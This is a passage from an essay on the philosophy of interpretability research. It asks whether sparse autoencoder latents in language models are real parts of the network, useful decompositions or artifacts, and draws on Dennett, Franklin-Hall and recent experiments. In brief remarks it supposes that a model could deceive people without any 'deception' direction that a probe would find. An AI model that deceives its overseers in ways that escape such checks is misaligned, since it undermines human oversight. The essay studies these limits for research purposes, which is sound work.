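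Almost any direction in a space this large has a gap around it. Among 32,768 random directions in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbor would be about 0.18. For Pythia-1.4b, it would be about 0.10. The real latents are closer together than random ones, so the gap around them isn't evidence that the network keeps its features apart. The network's activations may also well fill the space between the SAE's directions, as they would if a concept varied continuously.

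A gap in the similarities between separate dictionaries, such as the one EleutherAI found between its two clusters of pairs, is more informative than a gap within one dictionary. In the high-similarity pairs, two training runs had learned nearly the same direction for the feature, which is closer to agreement between independent sources of evidence. A wide gap between a latent and its neighbors in one dictionary may even count against that latent, since isolated latents were less stable in Lim and colleagues' experiments.

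## Discovered parts, artifacts or useful descriptions

Researchers who agree on the results of every SAE experiment so far can still disagree about what a latent is. One may think it stands for a part of the network that better methods will show more clearly, while another may think it is a convenient way to summarize activations. Some of this disagreement is about what later experiments will find, and some is only about when to use the word "real".

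### A definite list of features

The most ambitious view is that a network has a definite list of features, each with its own direction, and that better dictionaries will recover more of them. Bricken and colleagues expressed this hope in their conjecture about "true features". Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls this view the strong feature hypothesis and argues against it.

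Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions. Under the strong hypothesis, they represent everything this way, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand by studying that direction alone. If both were true, a complete catalog of features would fully describe the network, and someone could check a model's safety by searching the catalog for dangerous entries.

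*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the best philosophical case for something like a definite list of features, although it doesn't assume that features are directions. It adapts Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which holds that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted new observations so well without being roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks also predict new data accurately, so their internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent something, the explanation probably matches what the network does. They conclude that people should be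 realists about features and that each network has one correct underlying explanation.

The argument gives good reason to expect some structure inside a successful network, but not to expect that researchers have found it. In experiments with planted features, SAEs quite often achieve the supposed miracle of succeeding without finding the correct features. Plascencia's SAEs reconstructed artificial activations almost perfectly, yet none recovered the full dictionary. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) themselves describe two explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. One correct explanation may still exist in such a case, but predictive success hasn't identified it.

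Smith objects that a list of features would leave out variables that have a clear role inside a network but correspond to nothing in its input or output. The counter in a program that repeats a step ten times is a variable of this kind. If a network has variables like this, the passages that activate them may look unrelated, and researchers who rank latents by readability will discard them. Smith also doubts that a latent has the same meaning everywhere. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the passages that most strongly activated them suggested narrower meanings.

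Some knowledge may not be stored in any variable. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule that it doesn't store anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If a long search leads it to choose a move, the reason for that choice may not exist as a separate item anywhere in the system.

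This weakens a common argument for larger dictionaries. Claude could list even the London boroughs for which Anthropic's researchers found no latent. Inferring from this that the SAE missed features for those boroughs assumes that Claude can know about a borough only by having a direction for it.

Smith works on SAEs and doesn't think these arguments make them useless. A search for a direction that represents deception may well succeed. But if it fails, the network could still deceive people without such a direction.

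### A useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose concluded more modestly from their retraining experiments that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space. Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for canonical units with other methods or to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. This view has the advantage of being consistent with the experiments, since two seeds can give different dictionaries that may both be useful.

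It is hard to say what makes a decomposition good and not just convenient. If usefulness is the only standard, SAEs have to be judged against every other tool, including prompts, which can steer a model better than SAEs can but don't explain it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for standards that don't depend on the task. One comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changes to its details make it worse. They give an explanation $E$ the score

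$$hv(E)=\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. The explanation is hard to vary if the score is at a local maximum, so that no small change improves it.

This standard can distinguish the directions in the two dictionaries for the days of the week from the plane they span. Rotating one dictionary into the other loses no accuracy and hardly changes the complexity, so the exact directions are arbitrary. The plane is much harder to vary, because tilting it makes the reconstruction worse.

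Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAE explanations are often too easy to vary. A latent that barely affects the network's output is effectively a free parameter. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents without a clear reason. One remedy is to judge dictionaries by description length (the number of bits needed to state the explanation) instead of sparsity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

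The colored-shapes example shows why it might help. Suppose all nine combinations of three colors and three shapes are equally common. With nine latents, naming the active one takes $\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits. With six, naming one color and one shape takes $\log_2 3+\log_2 3$, which is also about 3.17 bits. The nine-latent dictionary had a lower sparsity penalty, but here it saves no bits on any input, and it takes more bits to write down because it contains more directions.

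However, the shortest description of a layer's activations may not describe the mechanism, because it also has to cover any information in them that later layers don't use.

### Judging latents one at a time

Researchers can judge each latent in a dictionary on its own evidence and conclude that some correspond to real features and others don't. This fits well with Wimsatt's criterion and with Eronen's version of it, in which robustness comes in degrees. Khalili (2023), in *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism*, explains that on Eronen's account the degree applies to people's commitment to a thing. Researchers therefore have less reason to believe in a latent that reappears in half of all training runs than in one that always reappears, but this doesn't mean that the first latent is half real.

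*Case Study*, an online evaluation of SAE features, grades latents in roughly this way, using standards from fields such as neuroscience and pharmacology. The strongest latents, which recur across seeds and can steer the model, come close to the grade "causally suggestive". Most latents in the dictionary get only the lowest grade, "proposed".

The evaluation is especially critical of labels. Calling a latent "deception" implies that the model has a concept of deception, but researchers have usually shown only that the latent fires on texts people consider deceptive. They rarely check whether it also fires on sarcasm or fiction. Some of the other verdicts are too harsh. For example, the evaluation lists agreement across architectures as untested, although Wang and colleagues tested it with Pythia and Mamba.

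Judging latents separately suits mixed evidence, because a researcher can accept that a Golden Gate Bridge feature is real without accepting thousands of others. But a latent can score well and still be the wrong unit. For example, a "blue square" latent might combine color and shape when the network represents them separately.

The philosopher Matthias Egg, whose work Khalili combines with Eronen's, holds that evidence supports belief in a thing only if no rival hypothesis seriously explains the same evidence. The "blue square" latent fails this condition no matter how many seeds it recurs across, because separate features for "blue" and "square" could explain everything it does. To apply the condition, researchers have to compare different ways of dividing the same activations, which they can't do by examining one latent at a time.

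### Subspaces and mechanisms in the weights

The network's units may also be something other than single directions. A plane is a more natural unit for the days of the week than any single latent. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a subspace that recurred across seeds, even though its individual latents did not.

However, recurrence alone can't identify the right subspace. GPT-2's whole activation space recurs in every training run, but it isn't useful as a part. Researchers would need to find the smallest subspaces that recur.

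Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, proposes decomposing the weights instead, using a method called parameter decomposition. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it shouldn't change the output on a text that doesn't need this fact. Sharkey calls the components that meet these requirements mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

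This reverses the usual order, in which researchers find features first and then look for connections between them. Smith similarly suggests that features may sometimes be a residue of the network's computations.

The case for parameter decomposition is that it could solve several problems at once. Its components must add up to the network's fixed weights, so they can't multiply as freely as SAE latents, which should limit splitting and absorption. The sum also can't leave out any mechanism. A feature can have several dimensions if its mechanism does, and a mechanism can extend over several layers.

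But the requirement that components add up to the weights doesn't determine where one mechanism ends and another begins. Suppose that a layer simply copies the plane containing the days of the week. Within that plane its weights are the identity matrix, and

$$I=u_1u_1^\top+u_2u_2^\top$$

for any two perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length 1. Preferring few active components hardly helps. If $u_1$ points toward Monday, Monday needs one component and every other day needs both, but $u_1$ could equally well point toward Tuesday. A single two-dimensional component seems more natural. Whether the method chooses it depends on how researchers weigh the number of active components against the complexity of each one.

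In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai questioned whether parameter decomposition is as different as it sounds. Shai rewrote part of the argument, replacing "parameter" with "activation", to show that much the same case could be made for the older methods. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition keeps most of the earlier ideas, but thought it would make terms such as "feature" less confusing. In June 2025, Sharkey stressed that the solutions existed only in theory, because the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to demonstrate them convincingly.

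### Several real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a reason to doubt that a system must have a single correct description. To explain in what sense beliefs are real, Dennett starts with a simpler case, a picture of five black bars made of 900 black or white dots, some of which are the wrong color. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions often takes fewer. An efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are wrong, but it saves nothing if half are wrong. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version.

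Suppose two people, Jones and Brown, bet on what the next dot will be. Jones relies on the bars and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found some order in the errors and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong less often. Both make money, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of the patterns real. He thinks two equally good ways of interpreting a person could disagree about important cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

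The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The two dictionaries for the days of the week are like these scales, since each reconstructs all seven days exactly. Two SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds are more like Jones and Brown, because each leaves some of the variance unexplained and they may fail on different tokens.

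Williams and colleagues defend a related view, explanatory pluralism, which holds that understanding a system may require several models that cut across one another. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The best decomposition for detecting deception may therefore differ from the best one for studying generalization. Dennett cites a similar example from Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects but an anteater only needs to find an area with plenty of ants.

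Dennett's test excludes descriptions that merely give each case its own name. Naming every possible 900-dot picture would require names up to 900 bits long, so sending the name instead of the picture wouldn't compress the data in general. An SAE with one latent for every training activation has a similar fault. Its dictionary is as long as the data it was supposed to compress, even though naming one of 8 billion latents takes only 33 bits. Smith compares endless cataloging to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

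The rule for reading a pattern has to count as part of the description too. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, points out that a row of zeros "encodes" the prime numbers if one picks the right positions, but all the information is in the rule for picking them. A powerful enough probe could similarly find a concept in a network that doesn't use it.

Many kinds of description still pass the test. Principal components can describe activations more briefly than a list of raw values, and so can a dictionary of compounds such as "blue square". Both would be real patterns in the activations, but not necessarily parts of the mechanism.

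### The problem of carving

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have no adequate rule for dividing a system into parts. In Franklin-Hall's example, a model that divides a neuron into quarters could correctly relate the neuron's inputs to its outputs, but it seems a much worse explanation than a model that refers to ion channels.

Quarter-neurons nevertheless pass Craver's tests for real components. Scientists can measure their properties with several kinds of instrument and can manipulate them to affect other things. Quarter-neurons exist in healthy animals, and the properties that matter for the neuron's behavior are as stable as that behavior. They are also mutually manipulable with the neuron, since changing a quarter can change what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron can change the quarter. Franklin-Hall objects to the possible reply that good parts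 are the ones scientists accept, comparing it to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognize as one.

It is easy to construct the equivalent of quarter-neurons in activation space. Take two latents with perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and replace them with

$$\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d_1-d_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The activation along these new directions varies on ordinary text, and a probe can read it. If steering along $d_1$ or $d_2$ affects the output, steering along at least one of the new directions usually will too.

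Franklin-Hall also argues that robustness can't solve the problem, because no instrument detects parts as such. An electron micrograph shows the density of the material at each point, and scientists decide where one part ends and another begins. An SAE produces a division as well as measurements. If independently trained SAEs return $d_1$ and $d_2$ and not the mixtures, their results match on the division itself, which is an advantage over the micrograph. But SAE training favors that division because it is sparse, so the match answers Franklin-Hall only if sparsity is a good guide to the network's parts.

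*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) proposes a different rule, which grounds good parts in robust explanatory relations. Applied to networks, the rule would presumably favor features that help explain many behaviors over those needed for only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise want explanations that reuse the same parts across tasks. Their example is induction heads, attention components that help a model continue repeated sequences and also contribute to many other tasks. They note that most current methods don't look for such reuse.

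### Where the views predict different results

The views differ in what their holders should expect from further research.

| View | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has a definite list of features | Better methods find the same directions even when their assumptions differ | Good methods continue to find different directions |
| A dictionary is a useful decomposition | The best dictionary depends on the task | One dictionary is best for every task |
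| Some latents are real and others are not | Latents that pass one kind of test are more likely to pass others | Results on different tests are unrelated |
| The units are subspaces | Later layers respond to the whole subspace and favor no direction within it | Later layers respond to particular directions within it |
| The units are mechanisms in the weights | Components of the weights predict the effects of new interventions better than latents do | Latents predict those effects equally well |
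| Several decompositions are correct | Each decomposition captures something that the others miss | One decomposition captures everything that the others do, just as briefly |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether latents that pass one test tend to pass others. Stable latents mattered more to GPT-2's predictions in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, but label quality hardly predicted whether steering worked in Jedryszek and Crook's.

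Other disagreements would remain even if the experimental results were complete. Suppose that every method finds the plane that represents the days of the week, and that later layers treat all directions in it alike. Someone who believes in a definite list of features could call the plane one two-dimensional feature, and someone who believes in subspaces would call it a subspace and mean the same thing. A pluralist could call both sets of axes real patterns, while a researcher who values dictionaries only as tools would call both convenient. All four would predict the same effect from any intervention. Dennett likewise let others decide whether to call his theory of real patterns realism, because he thought the theory was clearer than the label.

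Whether researchers call a latent a real part of the network or a useful description affects what they conclude from it. Someone who regards a "deception" latent as a real part may expect it to keep working on unfamiliar text or after further training, while someone who regards it as a convenient summary of the activations seen so far has reason to test it again in each new setting.
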